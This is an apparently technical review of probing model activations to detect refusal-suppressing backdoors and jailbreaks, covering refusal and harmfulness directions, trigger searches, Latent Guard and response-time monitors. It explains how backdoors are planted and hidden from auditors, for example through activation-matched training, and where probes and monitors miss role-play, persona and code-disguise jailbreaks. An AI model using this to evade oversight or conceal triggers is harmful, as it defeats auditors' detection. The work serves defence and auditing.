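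*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing ideas like this, with roughly 800 backdoored models built from six chat models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors suppress refusal, while others make answers strongly negative, turn the model against a particular person or make it label harmful messages as safe.

In an earlier version of the work, Hughes and colleagues compared the length of the refusal direction, before scaling it to one, at every layer of clean and backdoored models. In some models, the clean and backdoored versions had nearly equal lengths across layers. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the direction was slightly shorter in the middle layers of the backdoored versions. Hughes and colleagues judged this gap "unusable as a detector".

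This is not very surprising, because a backdoored model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones when the trigger is absent, so the average difference between the two kinds of prompt should stay about the same. The result also has little bearing on monitoring, because a trigger could lower the refusal score of every prompt that contains it without changing the size of the direction on clean prompts.

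The backdoored models probably differ from clean ones on ordinary prompts, though. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a clean copy's activations and outputs whenever the trigger was absent. With this constraint, refusal-suppressing backdoors worked on only about 9% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 39% for similar models trained without it. Part of the drop occurred because the constraint badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B in every run. Still, it seems hard to install such a backdoor without somewhat changing the model's activations on ordinary prompts, even if the change isn't visible in the size of the refusal direction.

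### Searching for the trigger

The refusal direction can also guide a search for an unknown trigger. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method for finding jailbreaks, uses the model's gradients to adjust a short suffix until a compliant answer becomes likely. Hughes and colleagues tried a version that also lowers the refusal score. It found more effective jailbreaks than plain GCG, but both methods recovered 0% of the planted triggers.

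The search fails for much the same reason as a simple alarm does. Many strings besides the planted trigger lower the refusal score, so a search that rewards low scores may end on one of those instead.

Trying strings one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behavior. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This test is easier than a real audit, because a real auditor's list might not contain the trigger. In some models, so many other tokens also worked that the trigger did not stand out, and in Qwen3-4B the refusal-suppressing trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model with this many jailbreaks is suspicious even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

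They then looked for a measure that separates planted triggers from jailbreaks. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the refusal score of input $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$. The gradient of $B$ with respect to $\theta$ describes how strongly the score depends on each weight, and the matrix

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

describes how this dependence changes when the input changes. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the biggest effect that a small input change of a given size can have on the dependence. For a candidate string $c$, Hughes and colleagues compute

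$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_c$ is a prompt with the string and $x_\varnothing$ is the same prompt without it. Their hypothesis is that a jailbreak only lowers the refusal score, whereas a planted trigger bypasses the weights that carry out refusal, which makes $\sigma_1$ fall as well. The ratio needs a trigger-free twin, but this is no obstacle in a search, because the auditor writes the prompts.

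In the earlier version, Hughes and colleagues scanned the vocabulary using this curvature measure together with the refusal score, and recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The later preprint omits that figure and uses the ratio as a filter. Of the strings that produced the unwanted behavior on at least 30% of prompts, the filter kept only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the triggers.

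This is promising, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The preprint's methods section gives a cutoff of 0.70, so it's unclear whether Hughes and colleagues chose 0.80 before seeing the results. They also average the triggers over attack types and plot one point per model size, so "nearly all" refers to a handful of points.

The filter may be useful even when it misses the exact trigger. In a Llama-3.1-8B model triggered by one politician's name, the names of other prominent politicians also lowered $\sigma_1$ sharply and suppressed refusal on up to 97% of prompts.

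Hughes and colleagues conclude that directions inside the model don't recover backdoors, because a backdoor's direction often differs from the direction for the behavior it causes. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version, describes this difference as consistent in its abstract. The finding is compatible with the drop that Zhang and colleagues measured, because a trigger can lower the refusal score a little while changing the activations mostly in other directions. In that case, a refusal probe detects only a small part of the trigger's effect.

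### Personas and answer formats also lower the score

Even if an auditor had a good substitute for the twin and could reliably detect drops in the refusal score, those drops would not be a useful warning of a trigger, because some ordinary changes of context also affect the score.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the multiple-choice format clearly lowers alignment with the refusal direction. In Qwen3-8B, the drop is close to zero.

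An earlier conversation turn seems to have less effect. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed a harmless question on a related topic, and the model's answer, before each harmful request. The share of harmful requests that activated a gate based on the refusal direction fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%.

Role-play has a much larger effect. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed harmful requests in four role-play settings, including a red-team exercise and a military intelligence scenario. They paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and subtracted the average activations, reading them at the template tokens just before the answer. If $r$ is this difference for plain requests and $\delta$ is the difference under role-play, then

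$$\frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

is 1 when role-play leaves the contrast along $r$ intact and 0 when it removes it.

Under role-play, the ratio in the later layers of three models was only 0.09 to 0.14 for requests that the model stopped refusing and 0.26 to 0.30 for requests that it still refused. A persona and a scenario can therefore remove about 70% of the refusal-side contrast without a trigger, even when the model still refuses. An alarm for such drops would also go off on a model that was working properly.

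The ratio doesn't show whether the scores of harmful requests fell or those of harmless requests rose, since it depends only on the gap between them. In two of the three models, the plain requests also came with a short system message that the role-play requests lacked. In the third, Gemma-2-9B, neither version had a system message, and the ratios were similar (0.11 and 0.26), so the difference in system messages probably isn't the main cause.

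Chowdhury and colleagues also added the lost contrast back to the activations, a kind of test that Zhang and colleagues did not run. With the best settings, the model refused every request that role-play had got it to answer. The perfect score is an optimistic estimate because they built and tested the correction on the same requests, but the contrast clearly influences refusal.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed the persona without a role-play prompt by computing a direction for a compliant persona and adding it to the activations at layer 20. This is a much cruder change than giving the model an ordinary persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the steered answers complied and 56% were incoherent.

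The persona direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding it therefore lowers the refusal score, but most of the change is perpendicular to refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the direction that role-play adds to a harmful prompt. Its cosine with refusal was −0.30, and −0.49 in the recurrent model RWKV-6.

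Zhong and Li argue that the persona blocks refusal late in the network, after the model has computed it. Strengthening the refusal direction at layer 14 of Llama left the refusal rate at about 3%, but strengthening it at layer 22 raised the rate to 43%. Removing the persona component at layer 22 restored the rate to 86%, and removing a random direction there had no effect. The highest rate, 97%, is less informative because it comes from removing the persona at layer 20, immediately after adding it. The design also partly guarantees a late effect, since a direction added at layer 20 can't change earlier layers.

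The layer at which a planted trigger acts also affects what a refusal probe can detect. If the trigger acts only in the late layers, a probe in the middle of the network will still give a high score to a harmful request that the model answers, and the auditor can treat that mismatch as a warning. If the trigger acts before the probe's layer, the score will be low. Zhang and colleagues' measurement at the final layer can't distinguish these cases, so repeating it at every layer would be useful and take little compute.

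## Whether the harmfulness signal survives when refusal is removed

A refusal probe can't distinguish a triggered harmful request from a harmless one, because the model is about to answer both. A harmfulness probe could if the trigger breaks only the step from detecting harm to refusing, because the activations would still show that the model detected harm. At the service with 1,000 harmful requests a day, the ten with the trigger would then score about as high as the other 990, so an alarm for high harmfulness scores could catch them too.

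The way a model processes tokens gives this argument some support. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so processing at the template tokens, which follow the instruction, cannot lower a harmfulness score read at the instruction's last token. Similarly, a trigger at the end of the request cannot affect a score read just before it. In some of the models that Hughes and colleagues trained, the trigger is the word "pls" after the request. At the token just before "pls", the model has read the whole request, and the activation is exactly what it would be without the trigger.

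However, the auditor doesn't know where a trigger begins, and many triggers come at the start of the prompt or run all the way through it. The model then reads the trigger before it reaches the end of the request, so the trigger can affect its judgment of harmfulness as well as its refusal. The architecture therefore allows the harmfulness signal to survive but doesn't guarantee it.

The harmfulness signal sometimes survives when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts separately for harmfulness and refusal, based on how close they lay to the reference clusters. The refusal scores were negative overall, meaning the prompts resembled ones the model accepts. Some types of jailbreak still had high harmfulness scores, but others apparently lower both scores.

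### Retraining a model to accept harmful requests

Fine-tuning is a closer test than jailbreaking because attackers often plant backdoors by fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found "minimal impact" on the internal harmfulness signal. This is encouraging because the training apparently made the models comply without blurring the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

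But the result may favor harmfulness over refusal less than it seems to. According to Zhao and colleagues' project page, the fine-tuning also had minimal impact on the models' internal "beliefs" about refusal. Taken literally, this means the models began to accept harmful requests while both signals stayed roughly the same, so the change must have been in how later steps use the signals. A refusal probe might then survive this kind of fine-tuning too. However, a nearly unchanged refusal signal is hard to reconcile with the finding that activations at the last token of the prompt cluster by whether the model refuses.

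A "minimal" change can still matter to an auditor. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average, harmful ones score 3.5, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 3, AUROC falls only from 0.993 to 0.983, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 88% to 75%.

The surviving score also may not measure harm at all. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built a harm direction in the same way as Zhao and colleagues, at the last token of the instruction. It then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which token that was, and in 71 of 75 training runs, the final token explained the scores. If most harmful examples end in a full stop and most harmless ones don't, a difference-of-means direction will partly detect full stops, and fine-tuning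 a model to comply would hardly change that.

Two popular data sets, AdvBench and Alpaca, have this flaw. Llorente-Saguer found that every harmful prompt in AdvBench ended in punctuation, compared with about 0.1% of the harmless prompts in Alpaca. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed the punctuation before fitting any probes.

This could also explain why Zhao and colleagues found consistent clustering by harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction, since that is where the final token has its most direct effect. But it is probably only part of the explanation. In the reply inversion task, adding the harmfulness direction made a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm, which a direction for full stops shouldn't do. And when *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared only scores with the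 same final token, models trained on the same recipe still agreed about as well on harm as on refusal, with an average corrected correlation of 0.74 in 21 of the recipes.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They say a system could cut off the model's response when Latent Guard flags the request. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe text.

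The largest difference was on persuasion prompts, which argue for a harmful request instead of stating it plainly. With Qwen2 as the model under attack, Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The test used only prompts that the model had failed to refuse, so harmfulness was still readable in most of these cases. This choice of prompts makes the test fairly relevant to triggers that suppress refusal.

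All the persuasion prompts were harmful, so the 75% detection rate doesn't account for false alarms. A detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Zhao and colleagues also tested Latent Guard on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, and it did well, but harmless requests with the same persuasive wording would be a better control.

On plainly worded requests, the ranking is reversed. Llorente-Saguer tested both detectors on three collections of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones:

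| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |

The plain requests are probably the better guide to a refusal-suppressing trigger. An attacker with a working trigger doesn't need to disguise the request, so the prompt may be a harmful question with an odd word attached. Llama Guard 3 should catch most of these. It is also a separate model that the attacker hasn't modified, whereas a probe depends on activations from the suspect model.

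The probe still has some advantages. It adds about 4 milliseconds to a request the model is already processing, while Llama Guard 3 takes 74 milliseconds, although Llorente-Saguer timed them on different graphics cards. A probe may also do better on disguised requests. Only a probe can show whether the suspect model itself represents a request as harmful, which an auditor needs to know to work out what a trigger does.

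### Abliterated models

Abliterated models allow a more direct test. Llorente-Saguer compared 12 small models, made up of three versions of one model from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). The base version is trained only to predict text, the instruction-tuned version is also trained as an assistant, and the abliterated version is the instruction-tuned one with its refusal direction removed.

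For each model, he fitted a direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, using max-pooled activations. He started from the difference of means and then adjusted the direction $w$ to increase

$$\hat{U}(w) = \frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{+}} \sum_{j=1}^{n_{-}} \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for a harmful prompt, $x_j$ is the activation for a harmless one, and $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of each. A pair contributes close to 1 if the harmful prompt scores much higher and close to 0 if it scores much lower, so $\hat{U}$ is a smooth version of AUROC.

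Llorente-Saguer reports that the abliterated models matched their instruction-tuned versions within 0.003 AUROC. That figure describes the average over the four families better than each family. The gap is at most 0.003 for Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, but the detailed results show a drop of 0.005 for Qwen3.5 and 0.007 for Qwen2.5. With the plain difference of means, the drop for Qwen2.5 is 0.014.

These differences are still small, but they look larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 83.4% to 71.8% in Qwen2.5 and rose from 85.7% to 89.4% in Llama-3.2. Both pairs of confidence intervals overlap, so neither change is clearly real. On average over the four families, the share fell from about 81% to 78%. Removing refusal therefore weakens the probe only slightly, if at all.

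The base models strengthen the case that harmfulness doesn't depend on refusal. Their AUROCs range from 0.970 to 0.987, even though they haven't been trained to refuse. The information that separates harmful from harmless prompts is present before refusal training, which seems to build on it. However, a base model's activations might separate the two groups by topic rather than by any judgment of harm.

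It's also not very surprising that the signal survives abliteration. Abliteration removes the refusal direction, and deleting that direction from the activations hardly affected max-pooled probes. The test shows that a model can lose refusal and keep a readable harm signal, but abliteration is designed to remove one direction and leave the rest alone, while backdoor training isn't limited in that way.

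### Using a probe on another version of the model

An auditor may want to fit a probe on a trusted model and use it on a suspect one. Llorente-Saguer tested this by fitting a difference-of-means direction on each version and applying it to the other two, always at the layer that worked best for the base model. Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

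| Family | Probe fitted on | Used on base | Used on instruction-tuned | Used on abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | Base | 0.974 / 67.5% | 0.978 / 75.4% | 0.981 / 73.3% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.979 / 70.6% | 0.988 / 82.7% | 0.988 / 74.9% |
| | Abliterated | 0.978 / 60.0% | 0.985 / 67.9% | 0.988 / 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | Base | 0.973 / 64.8% | 0.973 / 59.7% | 0.958 / 47.9% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.974 / 68.5% | 0.975 / 64.3% | 0.963 / 51.6% |
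| | Abliterated | 0.964 / 56.1% | 0.964 / 49.3% | 0.961 / 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | Base | 0.987 / 81.8% | 0.988 / 81.5% | 0.986 / 76.7% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.982 / 75.7% | 0.987 / 82.1% | 0.985 / 79.7% |
| | Abliterated | 0.979 / 72.7% | 0.984 / 79.7% | 0.984 / 78.5% |
| Gemma-3 | Base | 0.969 / 70.6% | 0.922 / 17.5% | 0.900 / 10.0% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.888 / 17.9% | 0.979 / 75.1% | 0.974 / 69.1% |
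| | Abliterated | 0.899 / 22.1% | 0.980 / 74.0% | 0.977 / 71.2% |

For an auditor, the most relevant test is to fit a probe on the instruction-tuned version and use it on the abliterated one, because the two differ mainly in whether they refuse. In all four families, this probe did about as well as one fitted on the abliterated model. It caught slightly less in Gemma-3 (69.1% compared with 71.2%) and slightly more in the other three.

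Probes transferred less reliably in the other direction, from abliterated models to instruction-tuned ones. For Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, probes fitted on the abliterated version caught a share of harmful prompts in the instruction-tuned version that was about 15 percentage points lower than that version's own probes caught. This gap may partly be chance, since the confidence intervals for these rates are often 10 to 20 points wide.

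Gemma-3 is the clear exception. At the strict threshold, a probe fitted on its base model caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 75.1% for a probe fitted on the instruction-tuned model itself. The base-model probe's AUROC of 0.922 might have looked acceptable on its own. The harm signal was still there, but instruction tuning had moved it to a very different direction. Llorente-Saguer leaves open why this happened only in Gemma-3.

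Instruction tuning caused the failure, not the removal of refusal, since probes transfer well between the instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of Gemma-3. Planting a backdoor in a finished chat model usually takes much less training than instruction tuning, so a probe trained on the clean model may well work on the backdoored one. This is a guess, though, and the Gemma-3 result is a reason to test it.

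Larger models did not show the same problem, but they all came from a family where transfer already worked, so it is unclear whether a larger Gemma model would fail. In Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, the base model's probe detected 81% to 88% of harmful prompts in the instruction-tuned versions. The biggest loss compared with the instruction-tuned model's own probe was about 9 points, at 4 billion parameters.

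Even the good results assume that the auditor sets a new threshold. Llorente-Saguer computed each detection rate from the scores of the model under test, so the threshold moved with the scores. Keeping the old threshold could give worse results. In the earlier example with averages of 0 and 3.5, the threshold for 1% false alarms is about 2.33. If a modified model's scores are all 1 point lower, AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold catches 57% of harmful requests instead of 88%. If the scores are all 1 point higher, the false-alarm rate rises to 9%.

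An auditor with access to the suspect model can avoid most of these problems by fitting the probe on that model. This takes only about 50 prompts of each kind, since the difference-of-means direction stops improving after that, and it doesn't require the trigger. The choice of layer still needs care, because in all three versions of Qwen2.5 the difference-of-means probe drops below an AUROC of 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, and works well again by layer 22.

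The auditor can't fit the probe on triggered prompts. Instruction tuning moved the harm signal to another direction in Gemma-3, and a trigger could do the same within one model whenever it appears. A probe fitted on ordinary prompts would then pass every test on ordinary prompts but miss the triggered ones.

### Permanent removal compared with a trigger

Fine-tuned and abliterated models have lost refusal for every input, whereas a backdoored model must keep refusing harmful requests until the trigger appears. It must therefore process harmful requests differently when they contain the trigger. The trigger could block refusal directly, or it could make the request look harmless to the model, which would then answer as it normally does. Training rewards both mechanisms equally if they produce the right output.

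The closest evidence from planted triggers seems to favor the second solution. Li and colleagues studied a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat in which the trigger shifted harmful prompts toward harmless ones. At layer 31, the triggered harmful prompts were more similar to harmless prompts than to other harmful prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process harmful questions as benign.

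But a loss of refusal alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose activations have three coordinates, one shared by all prompts, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. A harmless prompt is at (5, 0, 0), a harmful prompt at (5, 3, 8), and a triggered harmful prompt at (5, 3, 0). The trigger has removed refusal and left harmfulness unchanged. Yet the triggered prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the harmless prompt and 0.59 with the harmful one. Comparing whole activations would suggest that the model now represents the request as harmless, even though a harmfulness probe would give the same score with or without the trigger.

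The attack also failed on about a third of the triggered prompts in this model, so averages over all those prompts mix cases where the trigger worked with cases where it didn't. Li and colleagues' result is a reason to take the second solution seriously, but it's weak evidence that triggers usually work that way.

No published study seems to have measured both the harmfulness and refusal directions in a model with a planted trigger. Zhang and colleagues measured only refusal, but their setup would suit an experiment that measures both. They placed the trigger in the model's own earlier answer, so the user's final request is the same with and without the trigger. A harmfulness score taken at the end of that request would come from the same token in both cases, which would remove the problem with final punctuation. If the harmfulness score hardly changed while the refusal score fell, that would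 be the first direct support for probing harmfulness.

Some researchers have also trained backdoored models to keep their activations close to those of a clean model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes such an attacker in its tests. Under this constraint, Hughes and colleagues' refusal-suppressing backdoors mostly stopped working, but those that made answers negative still worked on about 68% of prompts, excluding the damaged Llama-3.1-8B models. In both papers, the matching applies only when the trigger is absent. It could hide a backdoor from an auditor who compares models on ordinary prompts, but it doesn't directly constrain the triggered activations that a harmfulness probe would need to flag. It is still unknown how well a probe would detect these backdoors.

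## When the model misjudges the request but recognises harm in its own answer

If the model processes a harmful request as harmless, a harmfulness probe on the request has nothing to detect. Some planted triggers may work this way, though nobody seems to have confirmed it. Chua and colleagues found something similar in unmodified models. In some successful jailbreaks, the request scores no higher for harmfulness than a harmless one, but a harmfulness signal appears once the model is writing its answer.

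### The harmfulness-refusal plane

Chua and colleagues plot each prompt's harmfulness score against its refusal score. Plain harmful requests score high on both, and harmless requests score low on both.

They then plotted successful attacks of three kinds, using one attack for each: DAN for persona framing, PAIR for rewriting and CodeAttack for code disguise. These are the positions at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B:

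| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal | Position during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | Harmful cluster |
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed | Harmful cluster |
| Rewriting | Negative | High | Harmful cluster |
| Code disguise | Near harmless requests | Near harmless requests | Separate region with weaker scores |
| Plain harmless request | Low | Low | Harmless cluster |

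A harmfulness probe on the request would catch persona framing but miss the other two. The persona framing result also fits Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that role-play removes most of the refusal-side contrast.

The high refusal score for rewriting is odd, because the model answers these prompts anyway. It also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. But He, Wang and colleagues found much the same thing in Llama-2-7B in *JailbreakScope*, where they trained probes at the last token of the prompt and applied them to seven jailbreaks. PAIR prompts looked harmful in the final layers, while code-style attacks such as CodeChameleon looked safe at every layer.

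He and colleagues describe this as the model's perception of harmfulness, but they probed the token where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal. Two of their three types of probe also gave directions that correspond to words like "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. Their result therefore mainly supports the refusal column of the table. They also observed that some jailbroken answers open with a refusal and then comply, which may partly explain why a successful attack can have a high refusal score.

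The harmfulness column needs more careful interpretation. In Llama, the score for rewriting is negative at nearly every layer, most strongly in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests resemble educational content, so the model represents them as less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. That could explain the negative scores in the late layers. But in the first few layers, the activation still depends heavily on the token at that position, and the model has barely processed the request as a whole. A strongly negative score there suggests that the direction partly measures how the prompt ends.

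This would match *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, where the final token explained the harmfulness scores in most training runs. Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections, AdvBench and UltraChat, so the two sets may differ in how they end as well as in harm. Some of the apparent misjudgment may therefore come from differences in wording, and comparing only prompts with the same final token would show how much.

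The position of rewritten prompts varies across models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Chua and colleagues describe them in one place as scoring moderate to high on both axes and in another as having negative harmfulness. Persuasion prompts also rewrite the request, and Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard still classified most of them as harmful in Qwen2. Code-disguised prompts are more consistent, since they overlap with harmless prompts in both models Chua and colleagues tested.

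### Directions read from the answer

To look for harmfulness during the answer, Chua and colleagues contrast three kinds of continuation:

- benign answers to harmless requests, such as a list of books on Roman history
- harmful answers to harmful requests, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction, because the model would otherwise refuse
- refusals of harmful requests, such as "I cannot help with that request"

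They average the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer, and then over all answers of the same kind. If $\mu_{\text{benign}}$, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{refused}}$ are the three averages, the response-side directions for harmfulness and refusal are

$$h_{\text{resp}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}, \qquad r_{\text{resp}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}} \rVert}$$

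The refusal contrast uses harmful requests on both sides, so the topic of the request should mostly cancel out. The harmfulness contrast doesn't control for topic or format, and instructions for making a bomb differ from a list of history books in both, as well as in harm.

The average for harmful answers appears in both formulas, with opposite signs, and this affects what the scores mean. Let $c = h_{\text{resp}} \cdot r_{\text{resp}}$ be the cosine between the two directions. Then

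$$h_{\text{resp}} \cdot (\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}) = c\,\lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}} \rVert$$

$$r_{\text{resp}} \cdot (\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}) = c\,\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert$$

Chua and colleagues report positive values of $c$ at layers 12 and 27: 0.45 and 0.27 in Llama, and 0.42 and 0.69 in Qwen. By the first equation, refusals score higher on the harmfulness direction than harmful answers do, on average. An alarm based on this direction could therefore respond most strongly to refusals. An auditor can easily correct for this, since refusals are recognisable from the text, but would misread the scores by ignoring it.

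*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem with a different answer-side classifier. Its scores mostly tracked the harmfulness of the request rather than whether the model would refuse. However, one in ten of the harmless requests that the model refused scored above 0.917, out of a maximum of 1.

### Where jailbroken answers fall

Answers to persona-framed and rewritten requests move into the region of ordinary harmful continuations, with high scores on both axes. Answers to code-disguised requests separate from harmless answers, but they form their own region with weaker scores. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content while generating it, even if it did not recognize the request as harmful. They add that the refusal signal comes too late to change the course of the answer.

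The second equation offers a simpler explanation for at least part of that refusal signal. Harmful answers score above benign ones on the refusal axis by $c$ times the gap on the harmfulness axis, which is 27% of that gap at layer 27 in Llama and 69% in Qwen. An answer can therefore score fairly high on refusal just because it is harmful, even if the model has no tendency to refuse. The evidence is stronger that the harmfulness signal returns, which is the finding an auditor needs.

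The separation would be harder to use in practice than it looks in the plot, because Chua and colleagues plotted the answer for each kind of attack at the token where that attack's signal peaks, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which token to pick. Their layer-by-layer averages are more reassuring. In Llama, the harmfulness scores are high across layers 8 to 28 for harmful, persona and rewriting answers, and moderate for code disguise. But Chua and colleagues developed the directions for HARC, their fine-tuning method, and don't report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

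A probe fitted on requests may miss the harmfulness signal in the answer. He and colleagues applied their prompt-trained probe to every token of an answer that Llama-2-7B gave under a jailbreak called DeepInception, and the score stayed on the safe side throughout. In another example, the model began by refusing and then complied. The probe gave a harmful reading during the refusal but not once the model began to comply, whereas a monitor should flag the compliance and not the refusal. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the probe was tracking refusal and that an auditor should fit a separate probe on answers.

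The geometry in Qwen supports the same conclusion. The cosine between the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the answer is only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27, so a probe fitted on requests captures only a small part of the difference between harmful and harmless answers.

Chua and colleagues repeated the analysis of the directions in Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B, for a total of five model families. In all five, the harmfulness and refusal directions separate in the answer, and each has a positive cosine with its counterpart from the prompt. The separation within the prompt varies more and is weakest in Mistral and Qwen. Chua and colleagues measured the positions of the attacks only in Llama and Qwen, so it's unknown whether a rewritten request also returns to the harmful cluster in the other three.

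### The cost of waiting for an answer

A probe on the request can stop the model before it starts answering. A response-side probe can only cut off an answer in progress, because its signal doesn't exist until the model has produced some output.

How much this matters depends on the answer. The first 32 tokens of a long set of instructions may contain little more than an introduction, but 32 tokens are enough for the name of a chemical or a command that deletes files. An operator can limit the damage by holding back the text until the first check is complete. At 50 tokens per second, this delays the start of the answer by about 0.6 seconds. The operator would also need to hold back later text until it is checked, because an answer can start harmlessly and become harmful later.

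Averaging over the first 32 tokens also weakens a signal that starts late. If the harmful content begins at the 25th token, only eight of the 32 activations contain it, so the average shows about a quarter of the full effect. If it begins at the 40th token, the average doesn't include it at all. A monitor for whole answers would need a moving average or separate readings throughout the answer.

Reading the activations earlier reduces the delay but also the accuracy. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations at an answer's first token to predict whether the full answer will be harmful. On five benchmarks and two models, its F1 scores were about 64 to 83 (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct). When it was trained on one benchmark and tested on the other four, its average scores fell to between 42 and 72.

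These scores make the method look better at detecting harmful answers than it is. On one benchmark with Qwen3-8B, it had an F1 score of 72 and an accuracy of 92.7%. Together with the results for the other detectors, these figures imply that it caught only 6 of 16 harmful answers, with 3 false alarms among 161 harmless ones. The F1 score seems to average over the harmful and harmless classes, and the harmless class is easy to get right. So the first token carries some information about what follows, but probably not enough for an auditor to rely on.

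Diffusion language models are an exception to the delay. They start with placeholders for the whole answer and fill them in over several steps, so the answer positions have activations before any text appears. *Beyond the Prompt* reads its answer-side signal at this stage and could use it to screen requests. Most language models write one token at a time, so they have no answer activations to read before they start writing.

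### What monitoring token by token requires

Extra computation is probably not the main obstacle. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads activations the model already computes as it writes. On 63 harmful prompts with Qwen3-8B, the monitor increased average response time by 2.34%.

Choosing which token to probe is harder. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) compared probes at two positions in the middle of an answer, the last token the model had written and an inserted copy of the template tokens that normally open the model's turn. Probes at the inserted tokens exceeded 99.5% validation accuracy and consistently beat those at the last written token. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama's activations, harmful and harmless answers became easier to separate at the inserted tokens as the answer grew longer, but harder at the last written token.

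This doesn't necessarily contradict Chua and colleagues, who averaged over 32 tokens. A single token may be a comma or part of a word, and its activation also has to help predict the next token. Still, the comparison suggests that a probe on only the newest token may not give a steady signal.

Inserting template tokens requires an extra step at each check, so a monitor would do it only occasionally. *Any-Depth Alignment* suggests intervals of about 100 tokens, which gives 20 checks in an answer of 2,000 tokens. If each check had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 9.5% of harmless answers of that length would set off an alarm. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report almost no false alarms on ordinary benchmarks, so the real figure may be much lower. Even so, an auditor should set the threshold using the false-alarm rate for whole answers, not for single checks.

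Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, temporarily appends "Note that this is" to an unfinished answer and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The measurement worked best immediately after harmful content and much less well later, so they check a random 20% of the steps and stop the answer if any result crosses a threshold.

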